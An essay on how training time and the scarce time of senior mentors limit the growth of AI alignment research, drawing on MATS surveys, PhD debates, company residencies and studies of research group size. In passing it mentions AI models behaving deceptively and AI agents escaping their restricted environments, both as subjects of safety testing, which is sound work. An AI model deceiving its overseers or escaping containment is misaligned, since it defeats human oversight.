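# Mentorship and training time as limits on the growth of AI alignment research

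## The argument that training time limits what money can buy

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Most newcomers learn it by working under a mentor, an experienced researcher who regularly guides their research. Some do this during a PhD or a residency at an AI company. Others take a fellowship, a paid research placement that usually lasts three to six months. Training latency is the calendar time between a person's decision to enter the field, or a funder's decision to pay for that person's entry, and the point when that person is doing productive research. It ranges from months to many years. Funders, training programmes and hiring managers all express some version of the worry that this latency, together with a shortage of mentors, limits how fast funding can produce research.

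### Where the money waits

Suppose a foundation decides to double its spending on alignment research next year. Something close to this has already happened. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and by far the largest philanthropic funder in the area, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. (Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people and running the programmes that do so. The totals therefore cover more than alignment research.)

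Money is delayed first at the foundation, where someone has to read proposals, judge whether applicants can do what they promise, and sometimes persuade a researcher to start a new project. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of hiring across the field, repeats an estimate by the former grantmaker Julian Hazell that between 30 and 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety. Coefficient Giving (2026) described itself as "acutely capacity-constrained" in a notice advertising ten or more jobs. Job advertisements are not neutral evidence of a shortage, and neither is *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which also asks its readers to apply. But the shortage is real enough that Coefficient Giving has been hiring to reduce it. Its technical AI safety team tripled in a year, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which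 fellows learn grantmaking by co-leading grant investigations with a mentor on that team.

A small research group that receives a grant to hire four more people will have plenty of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But people who already know the work have to spend time judging which applicants are good. The fellowships have the same problem at an earlier stage. Some receive thousands of applications per cohort, so reviewers can give each one very little time, and many programmes still take fewer people than they have room for.

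The next stage is supervised work, often through a fellowship. MATS, the largest of the technical fellowships, had trained 446 fellows by early 2026, according to its co-executive director Ryan Kidd in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Applications for its summer 2026 programme, which runs from June to August, closed on 18 January. About three quarters of fellows then stay for another six months, and a few for twelve. A fellow who stays the usual six extra months therefore finishes around the end of February 2027, more than a year after applying. Fellows are not held up by a lack of computing power, since MATS budgets $12,000 for it per fellow and most spend far less. They are limited by the supply of mentors. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and found that a senior researcher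 can guide only a few juniors before quality drops, even where there is money for more.

Employers must decide whom to hire at the end of a placement, but interviewees told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from people who do well under close supervision. An employer with no supervision to spare cannot risk a wrong guess, so it hires only people who need little supervision and relies on recommendations from colleagues it trusts. Kidd described the result for employers, who have the money and a clear need to hire but find that candidates fall below their bar. At some larger organisations, the obstacle was the internal allocation of posts, not mentorship. All this evidence comes from MATS's impressions of its conversations, and MATS itself trains people. It did not measure how many posts stay empty, or for how long.

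The last and least visible delay is the time a new hire needs before they can choose a good project without help, which may take years. Annual budgets don't show this delay because they record the salary as spent from the first month.

### Productive at what?

Training time depends on the level of skill a person needs to reach, because people become useful in stages. Supervised contributors produce useful results when someone else chooses the question and checks the work. Independent researchers, many of whom have employers, choose and complete worthwhile projects with little supervision. Research leads set research agendas and direct others.

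Older advice to newcomers usually has only two of these levels. Shah's *FAQ* (2021) separates research leads, who generate agendas, from helpers, who carry out the leads' projects and need less research experience. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* draws a similar line between leads and contributors. The middle level is worth adding because employers say those are the people they struggle to find and recognise.

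The bar for supervised contributors is fairly easy to state. According to a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, quoted by 80,000 Hours, someone who can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours is probably worth interviewing as a research engineer. 80,000 Hours also reports that people with strong quantitative backgrounds have reached a first job in under a year, though others may need several years. Nobody has an equally simple test for independence. It depends on research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the time, which MATS's interviewees found the hardest skill to develop. 80,000 Hours says the vast majority of research leads have a PhD.

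How long training takes also depends on when one starts counting. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, includes testimonials from two researchers whose careers show this. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, finished his undergraduate degree in 2020 and spent a year on three internships in AI safety. He considers his research in the first two unimportant, but valued what the year taught him about the work and the people doing it. He then joined Anthropic, where he had an excellent mentor. Marius Hobbhahn received a grant in 2022 to do safety research alongside his PhD, joined MATS in early 2023, and went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He went from grant to research lead in little more than a year. But he had started university in 2015, and had taken a master's degree and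 begun a PhD in machine learning specifically to prepare for this work, so the 2022 grant paid for the last part of training that had already lasted seven years. Bergal chose these people because they had done well, so neither career is a guide to what a typical newcomer can expect.

People in the field also differ in the kind of work they are good at. In 2024 MATS interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety about whom they wanted to hire, and sorted the answers into three archetypes, which Kidd restated on The Cognitive Revolution:

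- Iterators run experiments and push an existing line of research forward. They made up most of the field and most of the demand. Kidd's examples include Nanda and Ethan Perez of Anthropic.
- Connectors turn theoretical arguments about AI risk into new lines of empirical research. Kidd names Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Employers rarely advertise for connectors, since the good ones tend to be well known and often run an organisation already.
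- Amplifiers increase the number of people a team can manage well. Many research managers fit here: they help newcomers with planning, obstacles and communication so that the mentor can concentrate on the research. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most, and had trouble finding people who could both manage and follow the science.

A researcher's archetype is separate from their level of seniority. An iterator can be useful as a supervised contributor within months and may become a research lead much later. A connector has no such early stage, because few employers will pay a junior person for ideas alone. So funders who want more experiments and funders who want new research agendas face quite different waits, even if both say they are funding "more alignment researchers".

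This was the situation in 2024. At the end of 2025 employers still preferred iterators, but most technical organisations MATS spoke to expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more routine execution.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about training time, put as strictly as possible, goes like this:

1. More alignment research requires more people who can work with little supervision.
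2. Producing one such person takes years.
3. Producing them uses the time of senior researchers, and nobody can expand the supply of that time quickly.
4. Money cannot buy a substitute.
5. The time left is not much longer than the training.

Therefore extra funding becomes research slowly, and much of that research comes too late to matter.

Under Premise 1, supervised contributors can produce useful work, but each of them takes up part of a more experienced person's week. A group that adds only supervised contributors eventually has nobody with time to choose the questions and check the results, so paying another salary adds very little.

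Either of premises 2 and 3 could be true without the other. Training could be slow but open to any number of people, as it would be if universities had thousands of empty places and idle professors. It could also be quick but scarce, if a month with the right person were enough and there were only ten such people. The full argument claims that training is both slow and scarce. Premise 3 depends on mentor capacity, which is the number of newcomers the existing mentors can guide at once without an unacceptable loss of quality.

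Premise 4 has to rule out several ways of using money to get around the queue. A funder might hire experienced scientists from neighbouring fields, who arrive with most of their training done. Research managers might assign more newcomers to each mentor, or AI tools might do work that now needs a trained person. Any of these would defeat the premise if it worked well enough and at sufficient scale.

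Premise 5 introduces short timelines, the view that AI able to do most research, or to transform the world, is likely within a few years. Short timelines weaken the standard case for spending on recruitment, which Bergal calls the multiplier effect. Someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field, for the rest of that friend's career, has almost doubled their own lifetime impact. The impact falls slightly short of double because recruiting takes time, and over a long career the friend's training reduces it only a little more. If training takes three years and the career lasts thirty, 27 productive years remain. If only the next five years count, two remain, and the time the mentor loses must be subtracted from those two.

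The conclusion that the research will come too late depends on premise 5, short timelines. Someone who rejects that premise but accepts the other four can conclude only that extra money takes effect slowly, which would be a reason to start early and keep funding steady.

### Delay, rate limit and ceiling

People who say that training "limits" the field can mean three different things, and a funder should respond differently to each.

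A delay makes output arrive later but does not reduce it. If a foundation pays for 50 extra five-year PhD places starting in 2027, the field gains 50 graduates in 2032, assuming they all finish. The only drawback is the timing, and a foundation that wanted the graduates sooner would have needed to pay sooner.

A rate limit restricts how many people can be trained each year. If 100 mentors can each train three newcomers a year, they train 300 even when the budget would cover 600, and the rest of the money goes unspent. Over ten years they can still train 3,000 people, or more if some of the early trainees become mentors, so the useful way to spend money here is on producing mentors.

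A ceiling is a limit that a funder cannot raise by spending more or waiting longer. MATS's interviewees described one kind of work that comes close to having such a limit, which is building safety measures into the models AI companies sell without making those models worse at other things. Outsiders cannot study this work, and the companies fill the jobs largely from their own engineers. If a company has decided on 20 such posts, a foundation cannot buy a 21st and does better to spend its money on something else. The company could still create another post itself, so a ceiling for one buyer may not limit others.

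The years of training in premise 2 delay the field's growth, and the scarcity of senior time in premise 3 limits its rate. None of the five premises sets a maximum size, so a field with only these two problems could eventually grow as large as its funders wanted. The deadline in premise 5 removes the time this would take. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, the 50 people who graduate in 2032 will be worth no more to the foundation than the 21st post.

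## PhDs, lab residencies and experienced researchers who change field

Employers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to show whether someone can work independently. Premise 2, that it takes years to produce someone who can work with little supervision, is therefore easier to judge from longer routes into the field. A PhD is meant to prepare students to work independently and, in some cases, to become research leads. Junior posts and early-career residencies at AI companies are aimed at useful work under supervision, though some of the people who take them go further. Residencies for established scientists and engineers are intended to avoid most of the wait by teaching a new field to people who already know how to run research. If that works, it also casts doubt on premise 4, because money can buy training that somebody else has already provided.

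### How long a PhD takes, and what comes out on the way

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, puts the length of a PhD at three to seven years, depending on the country. British PhDs take three or four years and often follow a master's degree. American ones commonly take five or six, partly because they include coursework and students can enter straight from a first degree.

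Waiting for a place adds to the time a PhD takes. Most American machine learning programmes close applications around December and students start the following September, as *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warned people finishing fellowships in late 2024. Someone who decides on a PhD in January 2027 would apply that December, start in September 2028 and, on a five-year course, graduate in 2033. The applicant can do other work during the twenty months between deciding and starting.

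Students spend most of the five years after that doing research. In many well-run university labs, they spend the first year or two on projects shared with a senior student or a postdoc before turning to their own ideas. A single paper takes them between a few months and a year. So a student who works on alignment from the start contributes under supervision, and begins producing papers about four years before graduating. A funder who counts only graduates will overstate how much the delay holds back research.

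This holds only if the papers are about alignment. A doctorate trains students to predict whether a machine learning project will work, but by default it teaches them very little about whether the result would matter for safety. Students whose department has no interest in safety have to learn that through conferences, workshops or an internship. University budgets also limit the choice of topic. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* reports that its author regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power. Academics can still show that a method works on a small model, and the shortage hinders research on the internal workings of models less than research that requires training large ones.

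### Adam Gleave's case for the PhD

Most later advice on whether to do a PhD refers to an argument by Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI. His case for a PhD applies to research leads, who have to generate ideas and throw out the bad ones. He thinks people typically need around five years to acquire the skills and experience for that. In his view, someone who wants to contribute strongly to other people's experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a great team.

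Learning to judge research ideas takes a long time because beginners are slow to find out which of their ideas were bad. Testing one can easily take six months, so a person working alone tests about ten in five years. An experienced mentor can often see at once how promising an idea is and explain why. A student who brings a new idea to a weekly meeting, forty weeks a year, gets feedback on 200 ideas in the same five years. Gleave advises students to learn to predict the judgement of as many good researchers as possible, including other professors, postdocs and senior students. Students who start to disagree with their supervisor for reasons they can defend are on their way to leading research themselves.

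A mentor's judgment is only a prediction, and a student with one mediocre mentor could spend 200 meetings learning that person's mistakes. For this reason, Gleave thinks it matters enormously where people do their PhDs.

Gleave also values the freedom of a PhD. A student can usually count on three to five years of funding, enough time for two or more ambitious agendas, and can work on almost anything under a hands-off supervisor. Companies tend to set research agendas from above, so their engineers get less practice at choosing what to work on. Alignment non-profits often have fixed agendas too, and their staff may be too junior to mentor anyone well. Independent work offers freedom but no mentor. He thinks most people need at least an hour of a mentor's time every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough.

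### The replies

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* agrees that a doctorate builds research taste, and for much the same reason: students have ideas, watch them fail, and get better at judging the next ones. The disagreement is about the quality of the feedback. Supervisors have many students on different topics and may not be experts in any particular student's area. A student might get one meeting a week, and otherwise learns whether a project succeeded when reviewers accept or reject the paper, long after the work is over. Companies and non-profits usually offer more check-ins and a team to learn from. But the essay also says that having a great mentor matters more than any of this. Gleave would probably agree, and if that is right, the choice between university and company matters less than whether a good mentor has time to teach, which is the subject of premise 3.

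Some people think that five years as a research engineer on a good team is at least as good training as most PhDs. OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people with only an undergraduate degree, and the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study what happens inside AI models, have no graduate degrees. Most research leads at AI companies seem to have PhDs, as Gleave points out, but this doesn't show that the PhD made them research leads. Google DeepMind long expected its research scientists to have doctorates, so leads promoted from that group would have PhDs whether or not the degree helped them become leads.

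For premise 2, though, the number five matters most in this reply, because even people who think companies are as good as universities at training researchers expect the training to take about as long.

Academics who could supervise alignment PhDs are also leaving for industry, which offers better pay and more computing power. This reduces the number of students who can start each year but doesn't change how long a PhD takes. How much it matters depends on who else can train people. Some academics believe universities are the only institutions that can produce good researchers in large numbers over the next few years. Others expect AI companies to train many more alignment researchers than academia will, in which case a professor who moves to a company may keep mentoring there.

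The harshest critics would take almost any other job over a PhD with a supervisor who isn't honest and careful, because students in such groups can learn bad methods and a style of writing meant to impress. Gleave agrees that students should avoid those groups, but he thinks even an ordinary PhD trains people in habits that alignment research often lacks, such as comparing methods with baselines, repeating experiments with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He notices the lack of these habits most in work by people who have neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring.

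### Does research taste need years?

The evidence that a PhD makes people good researchers is mostly testimony from people who have one. Gleave has seen many students become good researchers under imperfect supervisors, but he admits that he can't say what would have happened otherwise, since admissions committees pick people who are already promising. A proper test would follow applicants who were narrowly admitted and others who were narrowly rejected, then ask experienced researchers to judge both groups' project proposals some years later without knowing which group each proposal came from. Nobody on either side of this debate cites such a study.

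Gleave's account of how people learn suggests that training is better measured in attempts than in years. If people develop taste by seeing ideas succeed and fail, the time they need is the number of attempts multiplied by the length of each. Nobody has measured how many attempts it takes, but if we assume ten for illustration, training would take five years at six months per attempt and about fourteen months at six weeks per attempt. Gleave notes that some kinds of research, such as mechanistic interpretability (working out step by step how a network computes its answers), give quick empirical feedback, so working without a mentor is less of a disadvantage there. Five years might therefore be about right for research with slow experiments but much too long for research with fast ones.

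Making more attempts helps much less with the other half of taste in alignment research, which is judging whether a result would make advanced AI systems safer. An experiment can show within weeks that a technique works on today's models, but it may take years to find out whether the technique matters for later ones, and by then the researcher has moved on. People seem to learn this judgment mainly by arguing with others who have thought about the question. Gleave recommends reading groups in which one member explains and defends another researcher's agenda and everyone else attacks it.

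### Junior posts and company residencies

A junior post gets people to useful work sooner. According to Gleave, engineers learn to build and run experiments faster in a company than at a university. He suggests a year or two in such a post even for some people who intend to do a PhD later. Someone who starts a PhD with those skills may be able to skip the apprentice stage and work on their own ideas earlier. The drawback is the pay cut when they return to university.

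Companies have also run residencies to bring in people from outside AI. OpenAI announced a six-month residency, starting in April 2022, to replace two earlier schemes, Scholars and Fellows. It moved away from coursework towards projects with OpenAI's own teams, and had one track for software engineers and another for researchers from fields such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience. The earlier schemes had led to more than 20 full-time hires in three years, or one in six of OpenAI's technical staff at the time. This is good evidence that a company can turn outsiders into employees within months. However, it doesn't show how soon they could work alone, and most of their work was general AI research.

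One of those hires, Christine McLeavey, studied machine learning from online courses for a year before joining OpenAI's programmes in 2018. She needed only months to complete a notable project, the music generator MuseNet, but about four years to reach the position she held at the time of the announcement, managing a team. OpenAI picked her story for an advertisement, so she probably advanced faster than most.

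Anthropic has more recent figures for its Fellows Program, which is specifically about AI safety. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Publication is a reasonable sign that someone can contribute to research under supervision. It is weak evidence that they can work independently, because Anthropic's researchers mentor the fellows and the research questions are among the company's own priorities.

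The Anthropic Residency is for experienced people. Anthropic opened applications in autumn 2026 to professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a senior rank, usually with responsibility for the direction of technical work), with no background in machine learning required. Residents spend six weeks, three months or six months on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. They have regular one-to-one meetings with a mentor, time for self-study and a computing budget. Anthropic pays them at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so a six-month resident costs $175,000 to $250,000 in pay, plus the mentor's time.

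Anthropic's reasoning for the programme is that AI research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, which senior people in other quantitative fields can often do already. They lack knowledge of frontier AI, but Anthropic believes it can teach them that in months. By the end, it wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time. This directly challenges premise 2, but the programme is still only a plan. Even as Anthropic describes it, residents start with other people's problems and an assigned mentor, so for the first few months they need the same scarce supervision as everyone else.

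MATS allows more time in its own Residency, which it launched in August 2026. The Residency lasts six to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. The Bridge track is for experienced academics and industry researchers from neighbouring fields who need time to build a record in AI safety, and MATS says it isn't for people new to research. The Anchor track offers a two-year staff position to capable researchers who want to develop an independent agenda without doing a PhD or postdoc. A third track, Incubation, is for founders of new agendas or organisations. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists salaries of $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Someone who applied in October 2026 could start in early 2027 and finish between that summer and early 2029. Even the longest residency is shorter than most PhDs, but only because residents have already done their basic research training.

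### What researchers lose by changing field

Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues measured the cost of changing direction in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They used about 26 million scientific papers, along with well over a million US patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with the journals its author had cited in earlier work. Let *a* be the list of how often the new paper cites each journal, and *b* the same list for the author's earlier papers. Then

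pivot = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The pivot is 0 when the author cites exactly the same mix of journals as before, and 1 when the author cites none of the same journals.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. About 7% of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, against about 2% of those with the largest. They found this penalty in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades. Working in a team did not remove it. Researchers whom outside events had pushed out of a topic or drawn into a new one, including during the COVID-19 pandemic, also faced a substantial penalty. This suggests that the penalty doesn't arise simply because weaker researchers change topic more often.

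An earlier version of the study went to The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the reviewer praised the data but thought Hill and colleagues paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also raised other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance.

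The size of a researcher's pivot into alignment depends heavily on which journals they cited before. Suppose that 90% of the references in a typical alignment paper are to machine learning publications and 10% to mathematics, and treat each group as a single journal for simplicity. A machine learning researcher whose earlier references were 95% machine learning and 5% mathematics has a pivot that rounds to zero. A mathematician with the opposite mix has a pivot of about 0.84. On this measure, the machine learning researcher should expect almost no penalty and the mathematician a large one.

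This is probably too optimistic for machine learning researchers. They keep their technical skills, their knowledge of which experiments tend to fail and most of their colleagues, and could plausibly do useful alignment experiments within months. But they have to learn which of those experiments matter for safety, and counting journals doesn't measure that kind of distance. They are still the strongest case against premise 2, because they need much less training than a PhD.

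The mathematician's prospects are harder to judge. Anthropic points out that many of its senior researchers began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. But that group includes only people who made the move successfully, and many made it when machine learning was a smaller field with less to learn. A mathematician may be excellent at choosing problems in mathematics because they have seen hundreds of proofs succeed or fail, but they haven't seen hundreds of training runs. If Gleave is right about how research taste develops, they will have to develop some of it again in the new field.

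Mathematicians can move into alignment more easily by choosing questions close to their earlier work. PIBBSS and Iliad, two organisations that support alignment research, planned a six-week residency for 2026 in which researchers would explore mathematical approaches with mentors who had already connected deep mathematics to machine learning experiments. The organisers wanted participants to win philanthropic funding afterwards, in some cases to start their own research groups. That goal is ambitious for six weeks and makes sense only for people who can already run a research programme.

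Security engineers may find it easiest to change field, as long as they keep doing security. Many have never published a paper, so the pivot measure can't be applied to them directly. But someone who has spent fifteen years breaking into computer systems can test whether an AI agent can escape the restricted environment its developers built for it, and needs to learn only how the agent works. The same person would be close to a beginner at designing a new way to train models to be honest. cleverhack lists a paid fellowship, M3, that recruits senior security professionals.

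Anthropic has tried this kind of short placement with scientists, in work only loosely related to alignment. Its STEM Fellows have PhDs and professional experience in subjects such as physics or the life sciences, and spend four months building tests of how well Claude models reason in those subjects, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. A pilot group of more than 20 produced datasets and tests that Anthropic now uses in training. The fellows could contribute quickly because Anthropic needed what they already knew. The programme does not show whether they could also become independent alignment researchers.

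Citations are an imperfect guide here, since a paper can help make AI systems safer without being cited much. The pivot penalty is also hard to use when deciding whom to fund. Hill and colleagues compared researchers who moved far from their earlier work with researchers who stayed close to it. A funder choosing between a 45-year-old physicist and a 23-year-old graduate needs a different comparison, because the graduate has no earlier work to leave. The physicist could do much worse in alignment than in physics and still become an independent researcher years before the graduate does.

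### The routes side by side

The only measured results in the table are the publication rate of Anthropic's fellows and the hit rates from the pivot study. "Opinion" marks an estimate by people in the field or an inference from what they say, and "plan" marks what a programme offers or hopes to achieve. Times are counted from the start of the placement or job and don't include the application process, which adds almost a year for a PhD.

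| Route | Time to first output | Time to independence | Supervision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | About a year, if the topic is alignment (opinion) | About five years to become a research lead, independence somewhat earlier (opinion) | At least an hour every other week, often weekly (opinion) |
| Junior post at a company | Months (opinion) | About five years on a good team (opinion) | A manager, with frequent check-ins (opinion) |
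| Anthropic Fellows Program | Over 65% publish work from the fellowship (data, but without dates) | No estimate | A mentor from Anthropic (plan) |
| Anthropic Residency for established leaders | Six weeks to six months (plan) | Ready for full-time AI research by the end, which may still mean supervised work (plan) | A mentor and regular one-to-one meetings (plan) |
| MATS Residency, Bridge track | Within six to 24 months (plan) | Largely independent from the start (plan) | Advice and research support, with little direction (plan) |
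| Machine learning researcher moving into alignment | Months (opinion) | Well under the length of a PhD (opinion) | Mainly help in choosing questions that matter for safety (opinion) |
| Mathematician moving into alignment | Months, on a question close to their old field (opinion) | No estimate; across science, about 2% of the furthest-moving papers are hits, against 7% of the nearest (data) | A mentor who knows machine learning experiments (opinion) |
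| Security engineer moving into AI security | Months (opinion) | Soon in security work, much later in other alignment research (opinion) | Little in security work, close to a beginner's elsewhere (opinion) |

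## How many newcomers a senior researcher can supervise

Almost everyone who enters alignment research needs a mentor at first, including experienced scientists from other fields. Premise 3, that nobody can quickly expand the supply of senior researchers' time, therefore depends partly on how much of that time each newcomer takes. A mentor's capacity, the number of newcomers they can guide well at once, is roughly the hours they will give to mentoring each week divided by the hours each newcomer needs. A mentor who sets aside six hours a week for newcomers who need two hours each can supervise three.

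### What mentors spend the time on

Selecting newcomers takes mentors' time before any of them arrive. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who spent 31 hours on the application and had nine interviews in one week. Most applicants had fewer interviews, but someone had to conduct each one. For the winter 2023–24 programme, individual MATS mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. At the lower rate, someone has to consider 38 applications for each fellow. MATS takes over part of this work by using coding tests and contractors for a first round of screening, but many mentors still set their own questions and make the final choice.

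Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor during the programme, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. At the Alignment Research Center, a small group that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, two or three hours is not uncommon. Another mentor, who works on the theory of when people can justifiably trust an AI system, gives each fellow an hour one-on-one, plus a two-hour group meeting.

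Between meetings, mentors read drafts and research logs, answer messages and help when an experiment doesn't work. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows how long their mentors spent communicating with them each week. The median answer was two hours and the average was three, so some mentors gave far more time than most. These figures exclude any time mentors spent reading or thinking alone.

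At the end, the mentor writes references. A reference doesn't take long to write, but only someone who has followed the work closely can write a useful one. Employers told MATS that they learned little from professors' recommendations, because every professor calls their students brilliant. The employers wanted a mentor's assessment of the person's research taste, speed, communication and independence.

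### What mentors get back

Suppose a newcomer works 40 hours a week at 20% of the mentor's hourly productivity and needs three hours of supervision. The newcomer does as much as the mentor would in eight hours, so the mentor gives up three hours and gains the equivalent of eight. More generally, if the newcomer works *h* hours at a fraction *p* of the mentor's productivity and needs *s* hours of supervision,

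net gain = *ph* − *s*

With three hours of supervision for 40 hours of work, the mentor breaks even when *p* is 7.5%.

Nobody seems to have measured *p* for new alignment researchers, but MATS's survey gives a rough indication. MATS asked fellows and mentors how many productive hours they had gained from research managers' help, and how large a grant would be worth as much to them as that help. Their answers imply that the average mentor valued a productive hour at $690 and the average fellow valued one at $160, or 23% as much. However, how much people value their time may not match how much research they do in it.

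On these figures, a mentor should take as many newcomers as possible. Thirteen would use 39 hours of the mentor's week and do the equivalent of 104 hours of work. Few mentors take anywhere near 13, and their survey answers suggest why. Of those surveyed, 95% said that time spent on one more fellow would have come at the expense of their own projects, and far fewer found that the programme had advanced their research agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this gap mainly to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks.

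### Why the gain shrinks

Newcomers get little done in their first weeks. In a hypothetical 12-week fellowship, a newcomer might work at 5% of the mentor's productivity and need five hours of help a week for the first three weeks, then work at 20% and need three hours a week for the other nine. The mentor might also spend 14 hours on selection and references. With 40-hour weeks, the newcomer would do the equivalent of 78 hours of the mentor's work and the mentor would spend 56 hours, for a net gain of 22 hours.

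Some projects also fail. If one in three produces nothing the mentor can use, the expected return falls from 78 hours to 52, and the mentor has a net loss of four hours on average. Newcomers learn from failed projects, but that doesn't advance the mentor's own research. A mentor does better when a fellow stays on for an extension, because the slow early weeks are over.

The calculation also assumes that each newcomer gets three hours however many there are. Suppose instead that a mentor has 12 hours a week for mentoring and divides them equally, and that newcomers get less done when they see less of the mentor. The productivity figures here are invented to show the pattern:

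| Newcomers | Hours of supervision each | Productivity relative to the mentor | Total work per week, in mentor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 20% | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 15% | 36 |
| 12 | 1 | 5% | 24 |

The mentor gets the most research done with six newcomers. But each newcomer gets less done in a group of six than in a group of four, and probably learns less. The number a mentor can supervise therefore depends partly on the mentor's goal. A mentor who mainly wants experiments run should take six, while one who mainly wants to train independent researchers might stop at four.

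The most able researchers may gain the least from mentoring. A newcomer who works at 20% of a good researcher's productivity might work at only 5% of an exceptional one's. The exceptional researcher would then give up three hours to get two hours' worth of work back. They can still save time if they choose the questions and leave the experiments to newcomers, who are usually much closer to them in coding skill than in research taste. But mentoring mainly produces trained researchers, who often go to work for someone else. Mentors who consider only their own projects will therefore take fewer newcomers than would be best for the field.

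### Brooks's law

Software engineers know a version of this problem as Brooks's law. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in the 1970s that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced programmers have to stop work to teach the new ones, and everybody has more colleagues to keep informed. If everyone on a team has to talk to everyone else, five people form 10 pairs and ten people form 45. *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (2019) reports that late additions to a team do often reduce productivity and that larger groups spend more time communicating, but that the gains from working together usually outweigh the loss of effort per person.

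A mentor with a paper due in six weeks would be wise to follow Brooks and not take on a fellow to help finish it. His advice applies less well to most of what fellows do, because they often have their own projects. Four fellows on separate projects each need to keep in touch only with the mentor, which makes four pairs, while a five-person team working on one piece of software has ten. A new fellow can also start on a question that nobody else is studying, and if they fail, the others can carry on. Brooks was concerned with when a project finishes, but a research group that slows down for two months to train people may still get more done over the next two years.

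### What happens in large academic groups

Academic careers provide some evidence about supervisors who divide their attention among many people. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) used a database of who trained whom to follow 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. A scientist's group size was the number of people their mentor trained in the five years before and after the scientist graduated. For each year, the largest quarter of groups were classed as big and the smallest quarter as small. Scientists "survived" in academia if they trained at least one person within 25 years.

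By the 1990s, the survival rate was 30% to 40% lower for people from big groups than for those from small ones. People from big groups still did worse when Xing and colleagues compared scientists with similar publication records and mentors. People whose mentors published more were also less likely to survive. Within big groups, people who stayed had written more papers with their mentor than those who left, but there was no such difference in small groups. Xing and colleagues think that busy mentors have little time for each person and that those who get the least time are the most likely to leave.

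Survivors from big groups had more citations and more trainees of their own than survivors from small ones. The revised version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups*. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports a survival gap of 38% to 48% in that version. Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, suggested in the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) that "fierce competition for the mentor's time and attention" may be the reason.

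These results don't show that big groups train people badly. Someone who leaves to do research at a company counts as a dropout, although in alignment research that is often the aim. Those from big groups who stay may look better partly because weaker researchers have already left. The comparison within big groups is more relevant to fellowships, since it suggests that a busy mentor does less harm to the people who still get to work with them. But mentors may write more papers with the students they already think are best.

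Students tended to meet with their mentors less often in both very small and large labs, according to *Mentoring practices predictive of doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort*, a preLights summary of a preprint. How often they met also depended on how the lab arranged meetings.

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, concluded that a discipline does better by supporting medium-sized research groups than large ones, though small groups need to reach a minimum size first. According to *Academic research groups* (2015), adding staff to a large group increases the amount of research but not its quality. Neither work measured what individual students learned.

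### What employers told MATS

The best-known evidence that supervision limits alignment research comes from 23 interviews by MATS in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman conducted all of them and wrote the analysis. MATS chose which organisations to interview from its own knowledge of the field. They included AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviews were about technical work, and some were about governance.

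Employers had too few senior staff to supervise new hires and worried that growing too fast would overwhelm them, so they hired people who needed very little supervision. They gave more weight to a strong recommendation from a colleague than to credentials, interviews or even publications. This makes it hard for newcomers to get a job until somebody has supervised them. Fellowships help by giving a mentor several months to watch them work.

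Some interviewees proposed four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. The trials would help them find people who can already work alone, though they wouldn't give anyone time to train the others.

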